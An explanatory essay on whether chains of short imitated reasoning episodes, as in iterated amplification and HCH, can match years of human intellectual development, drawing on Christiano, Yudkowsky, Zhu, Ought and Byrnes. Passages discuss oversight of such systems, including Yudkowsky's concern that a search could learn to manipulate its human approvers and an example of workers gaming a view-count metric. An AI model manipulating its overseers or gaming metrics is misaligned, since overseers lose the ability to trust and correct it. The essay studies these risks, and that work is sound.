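# Can short imitated reasoning episodes reproduce years-long human intellectual development?

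## What it means to build long thought out of short imitated episodes

Several proposals for training and overseeing advanced AI would build difficult reasoning out of many brief episodes of human thought, each short enough for a machine to learn to imitate. Whether this can work depends partly on how people come to understand hard subjects, which usually takes years.

An open problem in mathematics could get ten years of work in two ways. In the first, one mathematician spends the ten years growing into the field. She reads, gets stuck, teaches a course, and sometimes puts a problem aside and finds it easier when she returns to it, an effect psychologists call incubation. Now and then she undergoes conceptual change, acquiring a concept that she could not have expressed using the concepts she had before. By the end she also has a good deal of tacit knowledge, which she uses but cannot fully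 state, such as a sense of which lines of attack will fail. In the second, about 2,500 people work on the problem one after another for a day each, which adds up to the same number of hours. Each person reads what the earlier people left in a folder, works until evening, adds some pages and does not return, so nobody remembers the work of the days before.

Each day in the chain is an episode, a bounded stretch of reasoning that lasts from minutes to a day and that the reasoner doesn't remember afterwards. A worker is the person who carries out an episode, or a model imitating that person. Notes are anything written that passes from one episode to another, including questions, answers and partial results. The mathematician produces notes too, but her ten years also leave lasting changes in her memory, perception and concepts.

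### The parts of the scheme

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well a model is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which nobody can supply one. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's opinions, which may be poor, or it could learn from how transit systems turn out, where each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The paper proposes iterated amplification, in which people demonstrate only small pieces of such a task. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), uses the example of defending a computer network. A person splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. These parts are then split further,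 down to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

A model can learn a short episode by imitation learning, which means training it to predict what a demonstrator does next. For example, if an analyst marks thousands of log lines as suspicious or harmless, the model can learn to predict the analyst's mark on a new line. Training changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but ordinary use does not. If a user tells the model that the backup server always logs in at three in the morning, the model can allow for that as long as the text remains in its input. This is in-context learning, adaptation without any change to the weights, and it does not carry over to a new conversation. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) uses this forgetting between conversations to illustrate that most current systems lack continual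 learning. In the strict sense, learning is continual when it lastingly changes the learner and lets later learning build on earlier learning.

Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it hand sub-questions to many copies or assistants. Ought, a research organisation, explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. You have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, you get about 2,500 hours of work in your fifteen minutes, more than most people do in a year.

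Running the amplified system on every question is impractical, so the next step is distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate the system's answers. The Go program AlphaGo Zero works in a similar way, as Christiano describes in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search, guided by a learned guess about which moves are good. Training then improves the guess until it predicts what the search would have chosen. A better guess makes the search stronger, which gives the next round of training a better target.

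Go has a winner to learn from. Christiano and colleagues ran a comparable cycle with no outside score, on toy problems. One of them concerns a rule σ for shuffling up to 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). The worker, H, was in this case a short program standing in for a person. It could look up a single shuffle, and it knew how to halve a problem:

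$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find where an item lands after six shuffles, H asks the model X where it lands after three, then where an item starting from that position lands after three more. At first X answers at random, so H gets only the two or three shuffles it can work out alone. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then use X to work out four to seven shuffles, X learns to imitate the combined answers, and the range keeps doubling until it reaches 63. Meanwhile, another model learns to predict H's choices, so the researchers need to consult H less often.

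The finished model no longer splits tasks up. Christiano and colleagues describe it as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, but expect it to have learned a procedure that generally differs from the team's. Christiano's plan also combines imitation, which mainly gets each new model started, with other kinds of training. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes distillation as a mixture of imitation, reinforcement learning in which the amplified system helps to set the reward, and training against hostile inputs.

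The idealised form of this is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man named Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, he consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. One commenter pictures Hugh facing a conjecture that he could prove if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each lemma to a copy. The copy with lemma A breaks it into three smaller lemmas and sends those on, until some copy receives a lemma it can prove outright and the proofs are passed back up. The questions have to get smaller at each level, because if each Hugh merely passed his question along, the process would never end. Even a modest tree requires an enormous amount of work. Another commenter proposed ten levels, with ten questions and one day for each person, which comes to about 1.1 billion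 person-days, or more than four million working years, so a trained model would have to stand in for most of the people.

The underlying hypothesis, called factored cognition, is that hard thinking can be split into small, mostly self-contained tasks done by workers who do not see the whole problem. In the transit case, one worker estimates building costs from comparable projects and another estimates how often the trains will fail, and neither needs to know which design is currently favored.

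### Why the episodes are short

An imitation learner needs many examples, and someone must spend a whole episode producing each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a critic of Christiano's plan, gives this as the reason workers get one day per episode. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he says that nobody could collect enough labelled cases if each episode lasted a month.

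Suppose training takes a million examples. At 250 working days a year, a million one-day episodes would take 4,000 person-years of work, and a million one-month episodes would take about 83,000. If a day of work costs $500, the one-day episodes would cost $500 million and the one-month episodes a little over $10 billion. A million examples of the mathematician's decade would take ten million person-years, and none would be complete for ten years.

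Yudkowsky arrived at numbers of that size by asking how often one would have to compare a machine's predictions with a real person's day to expose a predictor that occasionally gives a harmful answer. He estimated a million times or more. Christiano replied that a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor would probably be enough. In the toy experiments, Christiano and colleagues consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. If each of the 24,000 consultations had taken a day of a person's time, the total would have been 96 working years; if each had taken a month, it would have been 2,000. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more consultations, and whatever the number, using months would take about twenty times as much of a person's time as using days.

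Short episodes are also easier to check. A reviewer can read a day's work in reasonable time, and because the worker starts fresh, whatever shaped the answer was either in the notes or in the worker from the start. Over a month, a worker could develop a long train of thought without ever writing it down. Ought's 2022 primer on factored cognition similarly argues that explicit steps let people supervise a language model's reasoning as well as its final result.

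The limit also restrains the worker. Zhu's FAQ suggests restricting how long an early assistant may reflect, so that it stays too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Zhu also worries that inputs such as "some weirdly compelling argument" could make a group of well-meaning workers behave unpredictably. A worker with one small question and a few pages of notes is less likely to encounter such an argument than one who reads freely for a month, and the argument's influence on that worker ends with the episode. This protection is only partial, because notes can pass on a persuasive falsehood as easily as a true result.

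### Results and development

People discussing these schemes often conflate two questions. The first is whether short episodes can produce the results of long development, such as a proof, a design or a correct answer. The second is whether they can reproduce the development itself, so that a reasoner gains new concepts and better judgement and can apply them to the next problem.

The confusion came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, where one commenter doubted that anyone could safely decompose the task of emulating a year of scientific reasoning at the level of John von Neumann. Someone replied that this was a "type error", because one decomposes the scientific problem, not the year somebody spends on it. The commenter accepted the correction but still doubted that anyone could safely decompose a problem whose solution seems to require such a year.

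Suppose the tree of Hughs does prove its conjecture. The proof is a result that a checker can go through line by line. But the Hugh who proved a lemma at the bottom may not know what it was for, and the Hugh at the top may have seen little more than a list of lemmas and a report that they hold. Given a related conjecture, fresh copies would start with only what is in the notes, while the mathematician would start from a different place because the earlier problem changed her. Development can also happen without the result, since most people who spend ten years in a field never settle its main conjecture.

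It is harder to say whether a distilled model has developed. Training makes lasting changes to its weights, but whether these amount to development depends on what the model has learned. Training on questions and answers favours whatever produces matching answers, and Christiano and colleagues allow that the model may reach them in a very different way from the workers. It might form concepts that none of the workers had, or it might acquire many shortcuts. Matching answers on familiar kinds of question would not distinguish the two, so better evidence would be its performance on a problem that requires the concept in a new setting.

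### The bound on one worker's understanding

However large the tree, each step of reasoning in it takes place in some worker during some episode. What a worker can understand is therefore at most what it knew at the start plus what it can learn in one episode:

$$U \le K + L(T)$$

Here K is the worker's starting knowledge and L(T) is the most it can learn in an episode of length T from the notes it receives. The sum is only approximate, because L also depends on K. A reader who knows algebra, for example, learns more from a page of calculus than one who doesn't. The sum doesn't include the number of workers, because a thousand extra copies can do more work but add to what any one worker understands only through the notes they write.

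Ought illustrates the limit with a question about field theories in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Someone who has never heard of that branch of physics probably cannot learn enough in fifteen minutes to answer well. In Yudkowsky's example, each worker has a day, which is enough to get from arithmetic to algebra, but he doubts that any number of them would invent a method that depends on calculus.

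People disagree about whether the limit on each worker also limits the whole system. When the commenter with the ten-level tree asked Christiano for the hardest problem the tree could solve, he guessed that it was roughly going from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. They could both be right, since Christiano was talking about the tree and the commenter about a person in it.

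Reading also takes time. If catching up on the notes takes R out of an episode of length T, then T − R is left for new work, and extra workers don't help once R reaches T. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay guessed that a scientist with a week could absorb the earlier findings in a day or two, and thought that 100,000 such scientists, one after another, could probably match one scientist working for a year. The same commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could safely match a single week of work. Another imagined problems so entangled that each scientist spends the whole week catching up and disappears before adding anything.

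There are three ways around the bound. First, better notes let a worker learn more in the time available, as when the folder holds a good textbook chapter instead of two hundred pages of rough working. Second, better-prepared workers start from a higher point. A laboratory could record its one-day episodes from people with ten years in the field, but their long development would then have happened outside the scheme, before the first episode. Third, training between rounds changes the weights, so the next round's workers start from a higher point than the last. Iterated amplification already does some of this, because its assistants improve from round to round, though the person coordinating them stays the same.

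Christiano thinks that people with only short periods to think will eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky does not see how notes can carry an understanding that none of the workers has. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation copies what people know but not how they learn. Some of his critics take a middle position and expect occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning to be enough. Ought set out to explore the question experimentally and left open which tasks, if any, would remain impossible this way.

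## The case that many short episodes can do the work of years

Christiano and Ought accept that one day limits how much a worker can understand. They argue that workers can still get much further together, because they can work one after another for as many days as a problem needs, and because training can compress a long sequence of days' work into a model that takes little compute to run.

### One round of training

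In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the computer trains the question-answering model X alongside a second model, H′, which learns to stand in for the worker H. Four processes run at once:

1. The computer draws a question. H asks a sub-question, X answers it, and H asks another in the light of that answer. After a fixed number of these turns H answers the original question, and the computer stores the whole exchange.
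2. H′ learns from the stored exchanges to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions with X, which produces a large collection of questions paired with answers.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any sub-questions.

H working with X is the amplified system, and training X on that system's answers is distillation. H′ has to keep learning throughout training because X improves, which changes the sub-answers H receives.

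One of the toy tasks shows how this loop can find answers that nobody supplied. The task uses a map of 64 places joined by 128 one-way roads, and the question is which stop comes first on the shortest route from x to y. H never sees the whole map and can only request a random neighbour of a place or check whether a road joins two places. It asks X for a first stop, then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are next to x, H asks X how far each one is from the destination and keeps the closer. As with the shuffles, X learns the easiest cases first, here neighbouring destinations, and then longer routes. Occasionally a random neighbour is a better stop than the one X would have suggested, and X learns the better answer.

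X learned this task and the other four almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI explains that each task has a quick direct method, which the researchers pretended not to know, and that piecing the answers together by hand from small steps would take exponentially more effort. X learned a quick method from a worker who knew only the slow one. This matters a good deal for Christiano's case because it means that an inefficient way of splitting up a problem can still teach an efficient way of solving it.

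### HCH as the limit of the loop

Write Xₙ for the model after n rounds of training. Each round then has the form

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big)$$

If distillation were perfect, X₁ would answer as H does alone, X₂ as H does with assistants who each answer like H alone, and every further round would add a level to the tree. HCH is the point at which another round changes nothing:

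$$\text{HCH} = \text{Amplify}^H(\text{HCH})$$

There are two versions of this ideal. In weak HCH, workers can only ask and answer questions, so whatever a worker learned during the day survives only in the answer. In strong HCH, which is what Christiano later meant by the term according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, workers can also message one another and can read and write a shared memory. For example, a worker who knows no calculus might have to help design a rocket. Zhu expects weak HCH to struggle with this and thinks strong HCH could manage it by building up the missing mathematics in the shared memory, but is unsure how this would work in detail.

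### A tree of 1,111,111 days

Suppose each worker has one day and asks ten sub-questions, and the questions go six levels down from the worker at the top. The total is

$$1 + 10 + 100 + \dots + 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}111{,}111 \text{ worker-days}$$

That comes to about 3,040 years of labour without a day off, or about 4,400 working years at 250 days a year.

How much of this work can build on earlier work depends on when the workers ask their questions. If each worker sends out all ten in the morning and combines the answers in the evening, the branches run side by side, and the longest chain from the bottom of the tree to the top passes through only seven workers. But a worker can also wait for each answer before wording the next question. The number of days in the line of dependent steps, S, for a tree of depth d is then

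$$S(d) = 1 + 10\,S(d-1), \qquad S(0) = 1$$

which gives 1,111,111 again for d = 6, because no two people ever work at the same time. The last worker at the bottom may be answering a question that exists only because of what a worker found three thousand years of labour earlier. Such a delay would be hopeless for a human team, but Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage of using models, since each copy can simply start when the previous one has finished.

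So the one-day limit caps how much any one worker can take in, not the number of steps in a line of reasoning. The worker at the top receives ten answers, which divide an eight-hour day into eleven stretches of about 44 minutes. Each answer is the product of 111,111 worker-days, or about 304 years of labour, and the worker has 44 minutes to read it and decide what to ask next. That is plenty of time to learn that a lemma holds, but it may be far too little to absorb a new way of looking at the whole subject.

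The worker doesn't have to start with a good plan. For a hard conjecture, Zhu suggests listing possible angles of attack and then trying each one. Each attempt usually leads to a new, smaller problem, which is handled the same way. Finding the angles can also be split into looking at one feature of the problem at a time and asking whether anyone has solved something similar. Ought also lets a worker ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" as the first sub-question, and then ask for the result of following that approach. In the tree above, 304 years of labour could go into choosing the method alone. Ought considers this the most important use of the tree, because the scheme then doesn't need someone at the top who already knows how to break the problem down.

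Errors are harder to deal with. If the final answer depends on all of the million answers at the bottom being right, an error rate of one in a million leaves only a 37 per cent chance that they all are. Christiano proposes asking several workers the same question and combining their answers. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better. But this works only to the extent that the workers make different mistakes, and copies of one person will often make the same one.

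### Why a day at a time might be enough

Zhu claims that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. If so, people with little time should eventually reach good enough answers, as Christiano expects, because someone can always add the next link. A finished proof breaks into small steps that a reader can check one at a time, but that doesn't mean anyone could have found it in such small steps. The person who found it may have needed the whole picture to see which step to take. Zhu's claim is about how insights are found, and neither Zhu nor Christiano offers much direct evidence for it.

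History offers some indirect evidence. Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem in the 1630s and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In between, people who never met passed along the problem and the tools for it in letters, journals and lectures. In this sense science already works in episodes, with writing and institutions carrying knowledge from one to the next. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about present-day organisations, which often do far better than any of their members could alone.

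They also expect copies of a model to be easier to organise than people, because the copies have no careers to protect and no conflicting interests. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still be trained on their better work in the next round. Gains of 10 per cent that survived distillation and kept compounding would produce more than a tenfold improvement after 25 rounds, but they might not keep compounding. Christiano uses the term "obstruction" for a level that amplification cannot push past, and regards the search for obstructions as one of the main ways to test the idea.

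The analogy with science is weakest on the length of an episode. A mathematician can spend ten years reaching the frontier of a field and still have thirty left to work there, while a one-day worker has to catch up and contribute within a day. Institutions also rely on people spending years together, which is much more than reading each other's notes. Zhu argues that a tree can stand in for one person thinking for a long time, and quickly concludes that it can also stand in for a team of such people, a corporation made of teams, and even an economy the size of America's. The later steps are plausible enough if the first one holds, but critics dispute the first.

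A proponent can make the problem smaller by recording experts. A hundred mathematicians with decades of experience, working 240 days each, would supply 24,000 expert days, as many as the most demanding toy task required. Zhu also imagines starting with a system trained on all of Wikipedia, so the first assistants would already have a great deal of written knowledge.

Recording experts only reuses development that has already happened, and a field that nobody has yet explored has no experts to record. Very small tasks would also waste some of the expertise, because they would leave an "impoverished overseer" with too little context to use it.

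Finally, Christiano is trying to build an assistant, not recreate a scientist's life. As Zhu describes the aim, the assistant would stay under its operators' control and be as capable as the AI that less careful developers could build. Zhu says the plan doesn't promise centuries' worth of philosophical progress. The hope is closer to matching what 1,000 competent people could do in ten years, which is 2.5 million worker-days, or a little over twice the total for the tree above. The assistant has to reason in ways its operators approve of, but it doesn't have to think like them or reach the conclusions they would have reached.

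Competition also counts against the scheme, however. At $500 a day, one question asked of the six-level tree would cost about $556 million, so the scheme depends on distillation to make the answers affordable. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano said, about a different source of inefficiency, that running even ten times slower than rival systems would almost certainly doom an approach. If rival systems come to gain a lot from long experience, the scheme will have to match that too.

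### Universality

Christiano also makes a more general claim, known as universality. He thinks a reasoner above some threshold of ability, given enough time, memory and assistants of the same ability, could reach any answer that a far more intelligent system could. He places chimpanzees below the threshold and most people past a certain level of intelligence above it.

Part of this follows from basic computer science. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, only reads and changes symbols according to a short list of rules, yet it can run any program. Workers who share a memory can follow the same rules, each doing one step. So if some program would answer a question, a large enough tree of workers can run it, but somebody has to find the program first. Ought likewise argues that when a tree fails, it is because the workers couldn't find the right program through short tasks, since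 they could have run it.

Zhu tries to make the larger claim believable with an example about Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140, and between 140 and 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

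$$2{,}000 \times 100 \times 100 \times 100 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}$$

With ten questions per worker, a tree that large needs twelve levels instead of six. Paying people to fill it would cost about $365 trillion, while perfect distillation would produce the same result in thirteen rounds of training. This saving is the most attractive feature of Christiano's plan, but it depends on a strong assumption. A model of ordinary size can replace a trillion days of work only if a much shorter method gives the same answers, as was known to be true for the toy tasks, and training finds that method.

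The ratios in the example are guesses, too. A slower thinker might need 100 times as long, or might stop making progress. Yudkowsky illustrates the second possibility with a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. Training a new network to imitate the results of longer runs won't improve its moves beyond that point, because the training uses no outside score of which moves are better.

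Even a tree that succeeds may do so without anyone in it understanding how. Zhu compares the workers in strong HCH to ants in a colony, and lists as an open problem whether people can safely split up every important task without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". If the workers are only moving symbols for a program they don't understand, their good judgement doesn't protect against what the program does. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but lie beyond human understanding. He proposes a stricter standard, that a question-answering system should be better informed than any particular simpler computation. A tree that blindly ran a clever program could give the right answer and still fail this standard if the workers couldn't report the information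 the program was using.

### What the proponents concede

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification does no better than letting the imitated person think for arbitrarily long. A tree of short-lived workers might do worse, because a person who thought for 3,000 years would change along the way.

Christiano himself describes a task that the tree cannot do. Imagine that a person's brain contains a random rule that gives a yes or no for every string of ones and zeros. The only way to consult the rule is to read the person a string, one digit per second, and wait for the answer. A string of 4,000 digits takes more than an hour to read, so no number of copies who each last an hour can give the answer, but one person with a little more time can. Christiano thinks the importance of such gaps depends on what the missing knowledge is about. For example, understanding a person's values may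 take more than a day, but he expects an assistant with a rough idea of them to be good enough if it stays under human control and can learn more later.

Christiano thinks experiments are the way to find out whether important problems split into short tasks. The toy results can't settle this, because the researchers chose problems with known decompositions and used a program in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues say these results are not evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. When Yudkowsky raised his calculus-based example, a method of training neural networks called Hessian-free optimization, Christiano proposed finding simpler tasks on which their predictions differed and testing those. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the exchange, leaned towards thinking that many important tasks don't decompose easily, but was optimistic that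 experiments could show which ones do.

Ought expects the hardest problems to be ones like the exercises in the middle of a mathematics textbook. Someone who opens the book there usually can't solve them, because they haven't built up the concepts and habits that come from solving many easier ones. Workers with fifteen minutes each would have to replace those habits with explicit written structures, much as early AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as symbols and rules. Ought hopes to do better mainly because its method can tolerate procedures that take an enormous amount of work, since a trained model would later replace them.

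Christiano's own example of a hard case is writing a textbook on general relativity using people who each have one day and have never learned calculus. Such a person may be unable to understand the theory in a day, whatever they are shown. The understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano commented that this sounds like a hard problem.

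## The objection that understanding cannot be handed on in notes

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a system of short-lived workers could never do. In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of inventing Hessian-free optimization. He asked how a long line of workers could invent the method if each could get only from arithmetic to algebra in a day.

Few engineers still used Hessian-free optimization by then, partly because, as Martens and Grosse (2015) explain, a single update can take hundreds of rounds of calculation. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that conveys it. A second derivative is easy to picture as acceleration, but he thought no such picture could teach Hessian-free optimization to someone without calculus well enough for them to use it in a design. If one did exist, he added, a person without calculus would be very unlikely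 to come up with it.

### What the workers would have to invent

Gradient descent, the ordinary way to train a network, calculates how the network's error changes when each weight changes slightly, then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) describes the trouble with this method when the error surface forms a long, narrow valley. Large steps bounce between the valley's walls, but steps small enough to avoid this make slow progress along the floor.

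Take a network with only two weights, x and y, and the error

$$E = 50x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

The slope is 100x in one direction and y in the other. If each step is 0.01 times the slope, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the multiplier is above 0.02, x overshoots by more each time. Newton's method avoids both problems by dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature, which is the rate at which that slope changes. Here the curvatures are 100 and 1, so the method subtracts x from x and y from y, and reaches the bottom in one step.

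In a real network, changing one weight also changes the slopes for the others. Fully describing the curvature therefore takes a table, called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. For a million weights, the table has a trillion entries, and Martens (2010), in *Deep Learning via HF*, points out that for large models nobody could calculate or even store it.

Hessian-free optimization uses the curvature without writing the table out. To find the curvature in some direction d, it measures the slopes, moves a tiny distance ε in that direction and measures them again:

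$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla E(\theta + \varepsilon d) - \nabla E(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

θ stands for the current weights, ∇E for the list of slopes and H for the table. In the small example, the slopes at x = 1 and y = 1 are 100 and 1. Moving x to 1.01 changes them to 101 and 1. Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives 100 and 0, which is the first column of the table. A second technique, conjugate gradient, makes a series of these probes and usually finds a good step long before it has tried every direction.

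To invent this, someone would need roughly the following, in order:

1. Arithmetic.
2. Algebra, with letters standing for numbers.
3. Functions, and the slope of a curve at a point, where calculus begins.
4. Slopes in many directions at once, and a way to trace them back through a network's layers.
5. Second derivatives, which measure curvature.
6. Vectors and matrices, for handling thousands of equations together.
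7. The Hessian and Newton's method.
8. Conjugate gradient.
9. Enough experience of training networks to suspect that curvature is the trouble.

A worker who has only one day stops after learning algebra. The next worker may find excellent notes on the subject that follows, but has to spend the day getting from arithmetic to algebra before they make sense.

That worker could still carry out much of the method. The probe in the formula requires measuring, subtracting and dividing, and a long enough set of instructions could reduce the measuring to arithmetic as well. Yudkowsky asks who would write the instructions. Even Martens started from a technique that optimization researchers had studied for decades, and found that standard versions failed on neural networks. One repair handles directions where the curvature is close to zero. A slope of 1 divided by a curvature of 0.001 gives a step of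 1,000, far beyond the region where the estimate can be trusted, while adding 0.1 to the curvature first cuts the step to about 10. Anyone who knows algebra can follow this repair after reading about it, but knowing where to look for it probably required understanding what the curvature estimate was for.

### The dilemma

If the workers do produce Hessian-free optimization and one of them understands it, Yudkowsky wants to know how that worker came to understand it in a day. If none of them understands it, they have been running a program that understands more than they do, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

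He compares this case to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which an English speaker answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside cannot use Chinese to order the food they like. Likewise, the workers may be kind, honest, and allowed to break the rules when something looks wrong, but they can't tell whether Hessian-free optimization is serving a good or bad purpose if they don't know what it is. Since Christiano's scheme relies on the workers' good intentions, Yudkowsky regards this as a problem of safety as well as ability.

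Workers could run such a program by trial and error, proposing training rules more or less at random, trying each on a small network and keeping those that reduce the error fastest. They wouldn't need calculus to read the error off a screen. If the score were the workers' own approval, Yudkowsky would expect a search much cleverer than they are to find ways of manipulating them. An objective score has a different problem, which is that it doesn't show what else a program does. He points out that people can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

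Harm can also arise without a clever search. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of workers decides to aim for more views. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the total by counting every view three times.

There may be a middle ground between one worker who understands everything and a crowd that understands nothing. Programmers often use software libraries without knowing how they work inside. Similarly, a worker designing the conjugate gradient step needs to know that something supplies the product Hd, but not how. If enough of the nine items could be packaged like this, each worker might understand one layer properly. Yudkowsky's objection would still apply to whoever first invents a package, because that person has to know what the next layer will need.

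### Christiano's replies

Christiano denied that his case for safety rests on good workers adding up to a good system. In his view, a system goes wrong because a specific process inside it searches for results nobody wants. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more able without introducing one, and repeat. Not every worker then needs to see the whole, provided no step depends on a blind search of the kind Yudkowsky described. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could end up running such a search, and said this would put the scheme "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without one.

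For the Rubik's Cube problem, he proposed oversight by a more capable system that can inspect the inner workings of the one it checks, along with methods for finding the situations in which a system is most likely to do harm. If either proved impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed." Zhu's FAQ compares such oversight to a tax audit, in which the system must justify its actions in as much detail as the auditor wants, and lists comprehensible explanations of a system's reasoning as a major open problem. These explanations are difficult for a subject like Hessian-free optimization, because either they must avoid calculus so that a one-day worker can follow them, or the workers must also divide up the task of understanding them.

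The experiments Christiano called for would not have included inventing Hessian-free optimization, since developing new algorithms was far beyond what machine learning could do in 2018. He believed short-lived workers could do things that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

Yudkowsky said he would worry somewhat less if the system were a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do good things. He also wondered whether people of below-average intelligence who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. So his doubt is partly about who the workers are and partly about how soon they forget.

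### A thousand textbooks and no time to learn

Steven Byrnes returned to this question in 2026, in a post about language models and in its comments. A commenter described a model with fixed weights that saves what it learns in a database and looks it up when needed. The commenter suggested that this database could come to hold the equivalent of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet.

Byrnes answered with the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC. Grog receives a database of a thousand textbooks and instructions to invent a cheaper solid-state lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. He looks up a rule in a laser safety manual about pulse lengths in nanoseconds and beam diameters. He doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is, and the entries that explain them are full of other words he doesn't know. Byrnes thinks Grog would need years of study before he could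 start on the design. By then he would find the database useful, as present-day engineers do the manual.

The commenter objected that a modern model, unlike Grog, already knows a lot, and that good textbooks explain how facts fit together. Byrnes replied that everyone is in Grog's position in fields that don't exist yet, and that an engineer who slept until 2100 would be just as helpless with that year's textbooks.

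Grog's books are still very useful. Notes are largely why a student today can learn in a few months what mathematicians took generations to work out. But the student changes while reading, so Byrnes's argument depends less on the quality of the notes than on whether the reader can change enough to use them.

### The linear algebra test

Byrnes's second thought experiment applies this question to a language model. Someone trains a model from scratch on text stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's input, without changing its weights, and ask difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model can't answer them or take the subject further.

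Linear algebra is a good choice because its concepts depend so heavily on one another. For instance, an eigenvector is an arrow that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. To understand this, a reader needs to know what a matrix is and what it means for a matrix to act on an arrow. A typical textbook sentence connects two such ideas, so it means nothing to a reader who has neither.

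Byrnes also claims that the model looks at its notes "with fresh eyes" at every step, a claim based on how these models work. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it makes a forward pass, in which the text goes through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layers below. The number of layers limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another within a pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack, with the same weights.

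Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out each unfamiliar concept from the one before. In one pass it can get ten concepts deep. If the answer to a question lies thirty concepts deep, the model has to write its next token without having understood the question. Byrnes argues that writing out its reasoning doesn't help, because whatever it writes only lengthens the textbook, and the next pass has to make sense of the longer text from the same starting point. In the bound U ≤ K + L(T), the worker's starting knowledge K is in the weights, and the episode T is only a single pass.

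The phrase "fresh eyes" is a slight overstatement, because the model stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens and doesn't recompute everything. But each layer can use only the results that lower layers produced. The most fully worked-out results therefore become available only near the top of the stack, where few layers remain to build on them.

Byrnes contrasts this with a woman who studies the same books for several weeks. Sentences that baffled her at first start to make sense, and she can understand her own notes because her brain has changed along with them. He thinks the notes wouldn't help her much if she could send them back to herself on the first day. He also wouldn't expect the model to do better with the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century.

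As indirect support, Byrnes notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle with unusual private software whose many interlocking parts appear nowhere on the internet. The spending is weak evidence, because companies would have good reason to pay for data even if models could learn whole subjects from their input. Rereading a shelf of textbooks for every question would be expensive.

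### Notes written for their own reader

The best reply in the discussion came from a commenter who agreed that the models of the time would fail the test, but argued that the number of layers a concept takes depends on how someone explains it. A model might work through a difficult text over many passes, then write a short explanation that its own lower layers can process quickly. Once the model has read that explanation, the stored results could hold a usable version of the concept for the next explanation to build on. In the example above, good notes would have to make a concept that takes 300 layers to work out understandable in fewer than 100.

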